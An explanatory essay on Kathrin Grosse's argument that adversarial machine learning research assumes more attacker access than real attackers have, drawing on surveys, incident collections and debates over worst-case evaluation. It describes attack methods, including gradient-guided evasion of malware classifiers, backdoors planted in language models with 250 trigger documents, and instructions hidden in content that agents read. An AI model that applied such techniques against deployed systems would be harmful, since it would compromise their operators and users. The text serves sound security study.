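# Kathrin Grosse on the gap between academic adversarial machine learning and real attacks

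## What Grosse argues, and the terms needed to follow it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can subvert machine learning systems through their data, inputs or outputs, and of how to defend against them. The field is roughly two decades old, and Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that it has produced thousands of papers. Kathrin Grosse, a security researcher in the field, has argued since 2022 that much of this literature is based on too little knowledge of how organisations use AI and how attackers target it. She says researchers tend to attack a single model in isolation, with generous access to it, while companies run their models inside larger systems, often give outsiders much less access, and share little about the attacks they suffer.

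Grosse earned a master's degree at Saarland University and, in 2021, a doctorate under Michael Backes at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. She then held postdoctoral posts with Battista Biggio in Cagliari and with Alexandre Alahi at EPFL in Lausanne, where she worked on the security of autonomous vehicles, before joining IBM Research in Zurich as a research scientist. She has since left IBM. SBA Research, a research centre in Vienna, lists her as a key researcher and describes her as independent. She also gives her affiliation as "Independent" in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on reporting attacks against AI agents (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026).

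Grosse criticizes the field from inside it, having designed attacks herself as a doctoral student. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) showed how to disguise malicious Android apps so that a neural network classified them as harmless.

### Threat models and the six attacks

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can do and wants. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) use the customary headings of knowledge, capabilities and goal. Knowledge covers the training data, the data that users later feed to the finished model, and the model's internal parameters, or weights. Capabilities cover what the attacker can alter (a training sample, its label, a later input) and whether the attacker can watch the outputs. The goal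 may be to attack availability, integrity or confidentiality. An attack on availability makes the system perform so badly that it may become unusable. An attack on integrity produces particular wrong outputs but leaves general performance intact, and an attack on confidentiality extracts the model or its training data. For example, a threat model for a mail filter might describe a spammer who knows roughly which words the filter penalizes, can reword a message but not alter the filter, and wants the message delivered.

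In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The query budget is the number of inputs an attacker can submit.

Most of the literature concerns six attacks, two of which take place during training. In poisoning, the attacker alters training data or labels so that the resulting model performs worse. For example, spammers can poison a mail filter by opening hundreds of accounts and reporting their own advertisements as "not spam" until the filter can no longer separate spam from legitimate mail. In the subtler backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern during training that later triggers an output of the attacker's choice. A door lock with face recognition could work correctly for years but open for anyone wearing a certain pair of yellow glasses, because someone added doctored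 photographs to its training set. The attacker has to reach such a system twice, first to plant the pattern and later to show it to the camera.

The other attacks target a finished model. Evasion means altering an input so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For instance, a spammer might write "fr3e m0ney" to get past a filter. Model stealing means copying a model's function without consent, usually by collecting its outputs for many queries. A firm could send thousands of photographs to a rival's plant-identification app and train its own app on the outputs.

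Membership inference and attribute inference threaten the privacy of the training data. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a given record was part of that data. Someone who holds a neighbour's medical record could submit it to a clinic's diagnostic model and judge from the output whether the model was trained on it. If it was, the neighbour was a patient there. In attribute inference, also known as property inference, the attacker infers a sensitive property of the training data, which normally requires the model's weights. A person who downloads a speech recogniser might work out from its weights that most of the recorded speakers were elderly. In its taxonomy of the field, NIST, the US standards institute, also lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks among the most widely studied attacks.

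Grosse's 2016 attack on malware classifiers is a white-box evasion attack. In its threat model, the attacker knows the whole model, wants malware to pass as harmless, and can only add entries to the app's manifest file, so that the app still works. The team described each app by a vector **x** of zeros and ones, with a one for every feature the app has, such as a particular system call or access to the internet. They trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 Android apps of which over 5,000 are malicious, and reached up to 97% accuracy. The attacker then looks for the smallest change **z** for which F(**x** + **z**) ≠ F(**x**), where F is the classifier. Because no formula gives **z** directly, the attack uses the model's derivatives to find the absent feature that would push the classification furthest towards "benign", adds it, and repeats until the classification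 flips or the permitted number of changes runs out. Up to 85% of the malicious apps were misclassified as benign this way.

Grosse's later criticism applies to this paper only in part. Grosse and colleagues took more care over the alteration than work on images usually required, because a disguised program that no longer runs is useless to its author. But they gave the attacker full knowledge, and they attacked a classifier they had built themselves because they knew of no mature public malware detector that used neural networks. Makers of real detectors keep secret how they turn programs into features, so an attacker would not have the vector **x** that the procedure starts from.

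### Three disconnects

In July 2022 Grosse spoke at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. Her abstract appears in the seminar report, *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2022). In it she drew on interviews with 15 practitioners and on the survey of 139 in *Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues). She wrote that real machine learning pipelines are often more complex than those studied in academic work, so academic results, especially defences, may not carry over. She also reported that poisoning and evasion do occur in practice, though neither "seems frequent (yet)".

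Her later talks turned this into a list of three disconnects between research and practice. Researchers study models instead of pipelines, they alter data in ways that are not feasible, and they make unrealistic assumptions. The list appears in nearly the same words in the abstracts of her talks at UNIL (the University of Lausanne) while she was at EPFL, in Lugano in June 2025 (USI's *Machine Learning Security in Practice* (2025)), and in Lisbon that November (NOVA LINCS's *From Practical Machine Learning Security to Incident Reporting* (2025)). For Lisbon, however, she wrote that "attackers aren't waiting" and already exploit these vulnerabilities, a much stronger claim than the "not frequent yet" of 2022.

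The abstracts leave the three points largely unexplained, but Apruzzese and colleagues, whose paper Dagstuhl lists among the results of the 2022 seminar, supply much of the detail. On the first point, they describe the model as one component in a chain. Other components collect and prepare the input before it reaches the model, and process the output before anyone acts on it. Some inputs never reach a model. For example, a network intrusion detector may send traffic that matches a known attack signature down a separate path without machine learning. Their example from Facebook concerns spam. Most papers on evading spam detectors assume a single classifier that blocks or allows content after reading it, so the spammer can see the decision. Apruzzese and colleagues class Facebook's real defence as "invisible" to ordinary users, who may not learn whether the system reacted, when, or why. Many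 black-box attacks depend on using the system's responses to improve the next attempt, which an attacker in that position cannot do.

The disconnect over alterations comes largely from the field's habit of working with images. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change each of them slightly without anyone noticing. A program, a bank transfer or a phishing page, however, must still work after the change. Computing the change may not be the hard part, either. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the hard part is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark.

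The third disconnect, over assumptions, mostly concerns access. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the training data, while most academic poisoning attacks need more. Grosse has the most direct evidence on this point, because the same paper compares the access researchers assume with what 271 practitioners reported about their own systems. The evidence on isolated models and infeasible alterations comes more from case studies and literature reviews. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% tested only neural networks, 63% dealt with computer vision, and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, the standard public datasets. These figures show that the research covers a narrow range of models, tasks and data, but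 they don't by themselves show that its results fail elsewhere.

A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar, in which Grosse did not take part, offered an explanation based on access and incentives rather than carelessness. Companies rarely open their systems to researchers. Getting permission can take months and require a confidentiality agreement, and testing without permission carries legal risk. Researchers also gain little from this work, because once the company patches the flaw, nobody can reproduce the experiment or try to improve on its result, and few people cite the paper. If the group is right, urging individual researchers to be more practical will not achieve much unless companies also share what they know.

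### The argument, reconstructed

Together, the talks and the joint papers form an argument with three premises. The wording and numbering here are a reconstruction, not Grosse's.

1. Research on attacking AI commonly assumes access that real attackers seldom have.
2. The attacks and failures that people report from practice are mostly simpler than the attacks that researchers study.
3. Organisations record too little about attacks for anyone to know which ones matter.
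4. Therefore researchers should study practical threat models, and they should collect incidents.

Premise 1 was the message of Grosse's 2024 talk at Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference, where she described research as "too generous with the attacker". On premise 2, Pustozerova and colleagues (Grosse is one of the two lead authors) write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks tuned to a particular model. Grosse and colleagues start *Why do so?* from premise 3, observing that little is known about how often machine learning is attacked in practice. Premise 3 also motivates the reporting proposals Grosse has since worked on, beginning with *Position* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024).

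Premise 3 weakens the support for premise 2, because a sparse record of attacks is weak evidence that real attacks are simple. Crude attacks may dominate the record because they are easier to notice, whereas a well-made adversarial example produces a wrong output that looks like any other mistake. This weakens the conclusion less than one might expect. The case for collecting incidents depends only on premise 3, and a good collection would show whether premise 2 is true. The case for practical threat models depends mainly on premise 1.

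It also rests on an unstated assumption that research effort should be guided by the access attackers have today. Many researchers disagree. Apruzzese and colleagues report their view that a security evaluation should assume the worst case, and that a system's safety should not depend on the attacker not knowing how it works. This view has considerable merit, because secrets leak, companies change their access settings, and a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less knowledge and no additional capabilities.

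Grosse and colleagues reply on economic grounds that attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost, and that defenders should likewise weigh the price of a defence against the likely loss. One can add that the worst case for a model is not the worst case for the system around it, since an attacker with unlimited resources might ignore the model and steal an administrator's password. The worst-case argument therefore justifies research on powerful attackers, but it gives no reason to assume they will attack only the model, and it does not help a company with a limited budget decide what to defend first.

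Grosse's argument does not imply that academic attacks are irrelevant, though it is often confused with that stronger claim. The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* invites that reading, and some practitioners come close to it. Berlin asked why Sophos should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past detection. But Grosse and colleagues found all six attacks applicable in practice and called for mitigations. They also said their work is no "fingerpointing exercise", since researchers had followed the best practices of threat modelling. In another joint paper with Grosse, Pustozerova and colleagues credit academic work with making AI more robust and with concepts that security testers now rely on. They also want defences against sophisticated attacks in place before such attacks become common, because the damage could be large.

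Calling an attack "applicable" means only that some of the organisations surveyed give outsiders the access it requires. It doesn't establish whether anyone has used that access, so several of the six attacks could still be very rare. But it does rule out treating any of them as impossible, or assuming without checking that a given system is exposed to all of them.

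## Threat models: the access researchers assume and the access attackers get

The best evidence on whether researchers assume too much access comes from the survey that Grosse and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024.

### What the survey asked

Between 21 April and 6 July 2023 the team recruited 271 practitioners through personal contacts, social media and Slack groups for people who work with AI. Participants were anonymous and unpaid. The team did not send the questionnaire to anyone who reported working only with tools like ChatGPT. The questionnaire had 43 questions, and people with several projects answered for one of them. About half (51.7%) had models in production. Seventy people left some questions blank, and most of the percentages below are shares of all 271, so blank answers lower them.

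The central questions covered four things an attacker might want: the training data, the ability to submit inputs, the model's outputs and its weights. For each, participants chose between "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" and "not accessible at all". They also estimated how many queries a third party could make over the model's lifetime, and how much of the training data came from public sources. The team drew researchers' assumptions from published surveys of attack papers. The figures on poisoning and backdoors, for instance, come from a review focused on computer vision that Grosse wrote with Antonio Emanuele Cinà and others.

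### What outsiders can reach

Outsiders could submit queries and see the outputs in 32.8% of cases, and had no access in 25.1%. Another 7.4% of participants accepted inputs from outsiders but did not share the outputs, and 1.8% gave outsiders access to everything. Among the 203 people who answered all four access questions, the two largest groups make up about 44% and about a third. Training data was closed in 71.6% of cases and open to third parties in 6.6%.

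These answers determine how many systems meet the requirements of each attack:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through direct data access | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Weights and inputs | 4.1% |
| Attribute inference | Weights | 4.8% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs, usually outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
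| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

Attacks that need only an ordinary user's access are possible against roughly a third of the systems, compared with about one in twenty for attacks that need the weights or the training data. The criticism that researchers assume attackers have too much access is therefore best supported for white-box attacks and direct tampering with training data.

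Grosse and colleagues group clients with employees and use "third party" only for access open to anyone, so the figures leave out paying customers who misuse their accounts. The 4.7% for backdoors may be too high, because participants reported whether outsiders could access the training data, which doesn't necessarily mean they could alter it.

However, an attacker doesn't always need direct access to a company's data. They can tamper with a web page before the company collects it. Among participants with closed training data, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model that other people build on. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, training them further on their own data, and only 24.3% used no third-party models. Of the 32 backdoor papers in the review, 12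 are about backdoors planted this way.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a way to trace the reuse of vulnerable models without surveying anyone. The researchers start from models flagged in a security database, search GitHub for code that names them, and use the tags on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to find models fine-tuned from them.

### How much data an attacker must alter

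In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers reviewed, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three even more. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered 10–30%, and in the rest less. Among practitioners, 30.3% used no public training data and 20.4% drew less than a tenth of their data from public sources. At most 10.7% drew 10–30% from public sources, the range that researchers studied most. This figure is an estimate because the answer options jump from "10%–15%" to "25%–50%".

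The comparison treats all data from public sources as data an attacker can alter, which overstates the attacker's access. If half of a company's training data comes from the web and an attacker controls one in a hundred of those pages, the attacker controls 0.5% of the data, not 50%. For the kinds of model in the review, the real mismatch is therefore probably larger than the survey figures imply.

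For large language models, however, the percentage of poisoned data may be the wrong measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding to the training data a fixed number of documents that each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team also found that the number of poisoned samples mattered, rather than their percentage, when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

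An attacker who can publish 250 web pages is far easier to imagine than one who controls a tenth of a company's data. The experiment tested only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and doesn't show how often an attacker could get documents into a company's fine-tuning set. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, the 10–30% mismatch, though real for the older vision papers, should not reassure anyone who trains a language model on text from the web.

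### How many queries an attacker needs

Query budgets show a similar mismatch. Of 11 black-box evasion attacks in a published comparison, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries per altered input. Only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range, and only limits above 100,000 were rarer, at 1.1%. Most practitioners who answered either allowed fewer than 100 queries or set no limit: 36.5% allowed no queries, 15.5% allowed some but fewer than 100, and 15.6% set no limit. Another 7.4% allowed between 1,000 and 100,000. The "no queries" group may include companies that allow a handful, because the lowest option in the printed questionnaire is "fewer than 10".

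An attack that needs *q* queries works against any system that allows *q* or more, so these attacks fit more than the 4.8% of systems whose limits fall in the matching range. For example, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against systems that allow up to 100,000, systems that allow more, and systems with no limit. Together these make up 24.1% of the sample (7.4% + 1.1% + 15.6%), five times the share found by matching ranges.

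Grosse and colleagues are inconsistent in how they count exposed models. Their tables and main findings match the range of queries an attack needs with the models that allow the same range, but their discussion and conclusion add up the shares from different ranges. For an attack that needs fewer than 100 queries, they estimate that 28.8–44.4% of the models are exposed. The lower figure counts the models that allow at least 100 queries, and the upper figure adds those that allow fewer than 100, where success depends on how many queries the attack needs.

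The combined shares weaken the claim that researchers study irrelevant settings, but they support the paper's advice to study attacks with fewer than 100 queries. Cutting the queries an attack needs from 1,000 to 100 brings only another 4.8% of systems within reach. Cutting them well below 100 could add another 15.5%.

The conference slides for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) give the number of queries an evasion attack needs "per attack point", that is, for each input the attacker wants to disguise, whereas practitioners reported a total for the model's whole lifetime. This difference limits the attacker. If each input takes 1,000 queries and the lifetime limit is 10,000, an attacker can disguise only ten inputs. That may be plenty for someone forging one identity check, but it is too few for a spammer who sends thousands of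 different messages.

Grosse has since applied the survey's numbers to model stealing. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Few of the experiments used fewer than 1,000 queries, and many used between 10,000 and 50,000. Attacks that start without any real images usually need millions, which the team thinks makes them useless under practical limits. The team also found that researchers more often assume an attacker with little knowledge of the target. The papers are generous in the number of queries they allow, partly because some attackers are given no real images and need more queries to make up for them.

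Query limits also vary. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) concerns defences that degrade a model's outputs so that a copy trained on them performs badly. Changing only the assumed query budget reduced the copy's loss of accuracy from 40% to a few percent. An attacker can raise the budget by paying for a higher tier or spreading queries over several accounts. The company can lower it just as easily, and Oliynyk and colleagues point to a monitoring defence that can cut off suspicious clients after as few as 100 queries.

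Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers study poisoning and backdoor attacks that alter less than 10% of the data, and evasion, model stealing and membership inference attacks that use fewer than 100 queries. They also want more work on attackers who can see outputs but not choose the inputs, which they found in about 10% of cases, and on attacks computed against one model and then used on another. Because access varies so much between companies, each system still needs its own assessment. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing such risks, includes a questionnaire adapted to each system. For a model that scores product reviews, for example, the questionnaire covers how easily an attacker could build a similar dataset by scraping reviews from the platform.

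### How far the answers can be trusted

The survey records what practitioners believe about their systems. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs may be wrong and that the real exposure may be higher. External measurements suggest that unintended access is a serious problem, at least for self-hosted language models. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) tested 384 publicly reachable services running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own machines. Without logging in, the researchers could generate text on 57% of them and list the installed models on 75%. According to *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), the software ships without built-in authentication, and an exposed service also lets strangers create, copy and delete models. The two studies show that an operator can give outsiders extensive access without meaning to, but not what share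 of all company systems are open, since both looked only at services already reachable from the internet.

The sample also leans towards rich countries. Of the participants, 77.1% worked for organisations with headquarters in North America or Europe, and all had to read English. Grosse and colleagues reply that the sample resembles the wider population of AI practitioners in age, education and gender, and they put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points. That margin assumes random sampling, but they recruited participants through contacts and Slack groups. A better sample would probably still show the large differences, such as 4.1% for white-box against 34.6% for black-box evasion, but it might not show the small ones, such as that between the 4.8% who allowed 100 to 1,000 queries (13 people) and the 7.4% in the next range (20 people).

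A more serious worry is that the answers date from spring 2023, before AI agents were common. Grosse and colleagues call their results a momentary picture and want others to track how access changes. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that agents have an attack surface that "fundamentally alters the threat model". An agent reads web pages, emails and files as it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. A company could truthfully answer that no outsider can query its model even if its agent reads messages from outsiders.

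Newer data on agents fill only part of the gap. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of those whose main users were known, 52% served employees and 40% external customers. About 70% used off-the-shelf models without adjusting the weights. Internal use restricts direct queries, much as in 2023, but does not protect an agent from instructions hidden in what it reads. A company that uses an unmodified model has no fine-tuning data of its own for attackers to target, but it depends on the supplier's security. Pan and colleagues did not ask what outsiders can reach, and they caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to agents, although they describe conventional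 models behind an interface reasonably well.

### The case for assuming a strong attacker

Even a perfectly accurate survey would not answer the researchers who want defences tested against the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the standard statement of their reasons in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century rule that only a cipher's key should need to stay secret. They allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system, and the design of a defence usually meets neither condition.

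Researchers also have reason to assume a powerful attacker when testing reliability, whether or not such an attacker exists. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone deliberately searching for a failure may find it. If a powerful attacker can't make the system fail, that is strong evidence that it won't fail by chance.

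The survey gives this position some unexpected support. Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between the access that companies give and practitioners' knowledge of security or AI security. They suspect that business models or the type of application matter more. If so, a company may open its model for commercial reasons even where a defence relies on keeping it closed.

Carlini and colleagues, however, write that the purpose of a study determines how to evaluate it, and that protecting a particular spam filter whose model the attacker cannot reach calls for a very different evaluation from measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. Oliynyk and colleagues similarly consider attacks with strong assumptions more useful for testing defences, and attacks with weak assumptions more informative about the threat to well-protected systems. Grosse's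 criticism holds against researchers who demonstrate an attack that assumes generous access and then present it as a danger to deployed systems, but it has little force against those who use the same attack to test a defence.

### Whether companies need robust models

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper for the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further than Grosse. They argue that most applications may have no immediate need for a robust model, which is one that an attacker cannot easily force into errors. Robust models take more computation to train, sometimes 100 to 1,000 times as much, and they usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

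Their argument rests on a simple comparison of error rates. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. The comparison assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that attacks do not raise the robust model's error rate, and that all errors are equally harmful. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*, and the robust model's is 1 − *A* + *z*. The two are equal when *z* = *Ap*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, even ignoring the cost of training.

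The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. If the attack costs ten times as much, the same calculation justifies giving up about 8.7 points of accuracy instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a fraudulent loan, where the money may vanish abroad, while an honest borrower approved by mistake might repay it. They make exceptions for governments, banks and firms that supply models to others, and they want every company to include robustness in its long-term plan.

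They also rate how realistic each type of attack is for an average company, based on their own judgement rather than measurements. They rate white-box attacks as impractical, which fits the low access reported in the 2023 survey, and black-box evasion as realistic. They rate poisoning by an attacker without inside knowledge as unrealistic, with *p* close to zero. This is harder to accept now that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model and so many companies build on models from elsewhere.

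Grosse and colleagues still call for mitigations despite the low exposure, because even a small share of vulnerable systems has to be defended. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a mitigation need not be a robust model. Raff and colleagues recommend signing training data cryptographically to reveal tampering, requiring registration before anyone can query a model, and checking a random sample of its predictions by hand, all of which would count as practical mitigations. The remaining dispute is over when a company should also pay for a robust model. That depends largely on *p*, the rate of attack, which a survey of access cannot measure.

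## Attacks in practice: what practitioners and incident records report

How often AI is attacked depends on what counts as an attack. Three questions sort most cases: whether there was an attacker, whether the AI component was the target, and whether the attacker used the model to compute the attack. A thief who copies customer records stored on the same server as a model is an attacker, but the model is not the target. Spammers who reword a message until it gets through an AI filter do target the AI, but they work by guesswork. Grosse's 2016 attack on malware classifiers uses an algorithm to choose each change from the network's derivatives, so the answer to all three questions would be yes if a criminal used it.

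Premise 2 combines two claims, that attackers often ignore the AI component and that they seldom compute anything when they do target it. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other.

### What 139 practitioners had seen

The fullest account of the survey behind *Why do so?* is *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). The team asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had, eight of them more than four times. When asked for a short description, only five (3.6% of the sample) described an identifiable attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, and four described other conventional attacks: two thefts of computing power (one by crypto-miners), an interception of traffic between two workflows, and a botnet. The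 other nine wrote nothing or too little to classify.

Three of the five identifiable attacks were evasion. One participant described users who spam a recruitment system to improve their chances, and two described image recognition errors that sent autonomous vehicles on dangerous paths. The other two attacks were poisoning. One participant mentioned only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs", and another described labellers at a partner company who felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged their work.

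Several of these cases are hard to classify, as are some that participants mentioned elsewhere in the questionnaire:

| Event | Was there an attacker? | Was the AI the target? | Was the method computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers stall or sabotage their work | Yes, if they sabotaged it | Yes | No |
| Image recognition errors endanger a vehicle | Doubtful | Unknown | Unknown |
| One family of malware dominates a detector's data and worsens the model | Yes, but not of the model | No | No |
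| Users test comments to learn what a spam filter catches | Yes | Yes | No, trial and error |
| Crypto-miners take over a company's machines | Yes | No | No |

A labeller who stalls merely delays the project, so only the deliberately wrong labels count as poisoning. The labellers had legitimate access to the data, so keeping outsiders out would not have stopped them.

The participants who reported the vehicle errors doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Without an attacker, these were AI incidents but not AI security incidents, although Grosse and colleagues counted them as evasion. In the malware case, the participant called the event "kind of like a poisoning attack" but blamed a badly configured filter. Malware authors are attackers, but nothing suggests they were trying to alter this model.

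The users who tested comments watched how the filter reacted, adjusted their text and shared what they learned. Their method falls between blind guessing and computation, because they skilfully adapted it to the model but did not use an algorithm to produce it.

Without the two doubtful vehicle cases and the vague poisoning reply, two clear attacks on machine learning remain, or 1.4% of the sample. If all nine unclear replies and all six breaches involved attacks on machine learning, the total would be 20 people, or 14.4%. Grosse and colleagues assume that the breaches were unrelated to machine learning but say they cannot be sure. The sample also included 35 academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the count.

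The survey counted people who had ever seen an attack, so these percentages don't measure the share of inputs that are attacked, which is the rate that the case for a robust model depends on. A recruitment system could receive thousands of manipulated applications and add only one person to the total.

The survey better supports the claim that attackers often ignore the AI component. Before naming any specific attack, the team asked participants for their most pressing security challenges in AI. Participants mentioned conventional security problems, such as access control or flaws in open-source packages, 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. One wrote that traditional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent". These answers are about concerns rather than events, but they agree with the descriptions, in which breaches and other conventional attacks outnumber identifiable attacks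 on machine learning by ten to five.

### The collection of 32 incidents

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, combines earlier reports with newly collected ones in a database of 32 AI security incidents. It examines what the attackers targeted and wanted, what might have prevented each incident, and what caused it, which a short questionnaire answer rarely explains.

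Many of the incidents arose because organisations had not followed established practice in security or in privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit how much personal data a system exposes. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access control may provide some protection against direct attacks on the AI, but they found little scientific work on best practices.

The 32 cases were gathered wherever they could be found, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of attack. Neglected security practice is also a cause of attacks rather than a method. A stranger with a stolen password can get in through an unprotected interface, but so can someone running an elaborate model-stealing algorithm. The finding is therefore more direct support for Grosse's advice to look at the whole system than for the claim that attackers use simple methods.

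### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues studied attackers' methods directly, prompted in part by Grosse. According to the slides for their paper's February 2023 presentation, the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar opened with Grosse's talk on the survey of 139, and attendees from industry repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess". On a call a week later, Apruzzese and Fabio Pierazzi, who became a co-author, asked whether real attackers compute gradients, the derivatives that show which small changes to an input would most alter a model's output.

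They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, which range from discrimination to misinformation. These counts are weak evidence because a journalist could describe an evasion attack without using either search term.

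Apruzzese and colleagues got better evidence from a case study of phishing pages. A cybersecurity company let them examine the logs of a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to compare logos, find login forms and spot imitations of known sites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted web domains and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The pages they discarded simply looked unlike anything in the detector's training data.

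The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, often several at once. The attackers had changed the style of the company name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped it in 20. Another 16 pages left out the company name. Phishers have used such tricks against text recognition software for decades, and the tricks still confused a modern detector.

Real attackers targeted the AI component here, but the researchers saw no sign of computation in the attacks. They say they cannot rule it out, because a blurred logo looks the same whether a person or an algorithm chose the blur. To be certain, they would have to ask the attacker. A slide near the end of the talk repeats the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)".

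The result is also limited because the researchers looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain. An effective adversarial example should make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would pass as harmless and never reach an analyst. The study is good evidence that crude methods work against a commercial system, but much weaker evidence that attackers do not use sophisticated ones.

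The well-known public cases have the same gap. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) cites three attacks in which the AI component was plainly the target. Attackers poisoned VirusTotal's malware detection so that it flagged harmless files, others evaded the facial recognition of the Chinese financial company Ant Group to impersonate victims, and others poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began to post discriminatory messages. The paper does not say that any of the attackers computed their method against the model.

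### Few reports, or few attacks?

Grosse and colleagues conclude from the survey that attacks on machine learning are less common than conventional ones. The step from few reports to few attacks needs care, because the number of published reports depends on three quantities:

reports = attacks × share noticed × share disclosed

If organisations notice one attack in ten and disclose one in ten of those, 1,000 attacks produce ten reports, the same number that ten attacks would produce if organisations noticed and disclosed them all.

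Incident records also distort the mix of attacks because victims detect some kinds more often than others. Suppose crude and computed attacks are equally common, but victims notice half of the crude ones and one in twenty of the computed ones. Crude attacks would then outnumber computed ones ten to one in the records, even if victims disclosed everything they noticed.

Victims probably notice few attacks. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. None monitored their models for adversarial attacks. Some tracked accuracy, which could reveal poisoning that makes a model much worse but probably would not reveal a small number of successful evasions.

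Some participants who knew about adversarial machine learning misunderstood it. One participant's company offered its models through a public interface, but the participant believed an attacker would need access to the company's back end to use adversarial examples. Someone who believed this would have no reason to look for attacks through the interface.

One participant, who worked for a defence contractor and had colleagues specialising in machine learning security, said of such attacks that "we see it all the time". Those specialists may notice attacks that other companies miss, or military systems may attract more attackers. Twenty-one interviews are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, and Mink and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents the profession.

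The survey of 139 people allows a rough test of whether attacks go unnoticed because people don't know about adversarial machine learning. If so, those who do know about it should report more circumventions. Grosse and colleagues compared the 40 participants who claimed such knowledge with the other 99 and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.15). This is only slight evidence against the explanation, because with just 24 positive answers the test could easily miss a real difference. Those answers also included crypto-miners and data breaches, which people can recognise without special knowledge.

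Secrecy also keeps reports out of the record. Grosse and colleagues drew on published incidents for their collection of 32, but these lacked crucial information about the company and the AI application, so the team could not study the attackers' motives thoroughly. Secrecy explains less of the survey's result, because participants answered anonymously and still described only five identifiable attacks. Some may still have withheld details. One of the nine unclear replies reads "no details", and one person invited to the survey declined because of confidentiality.

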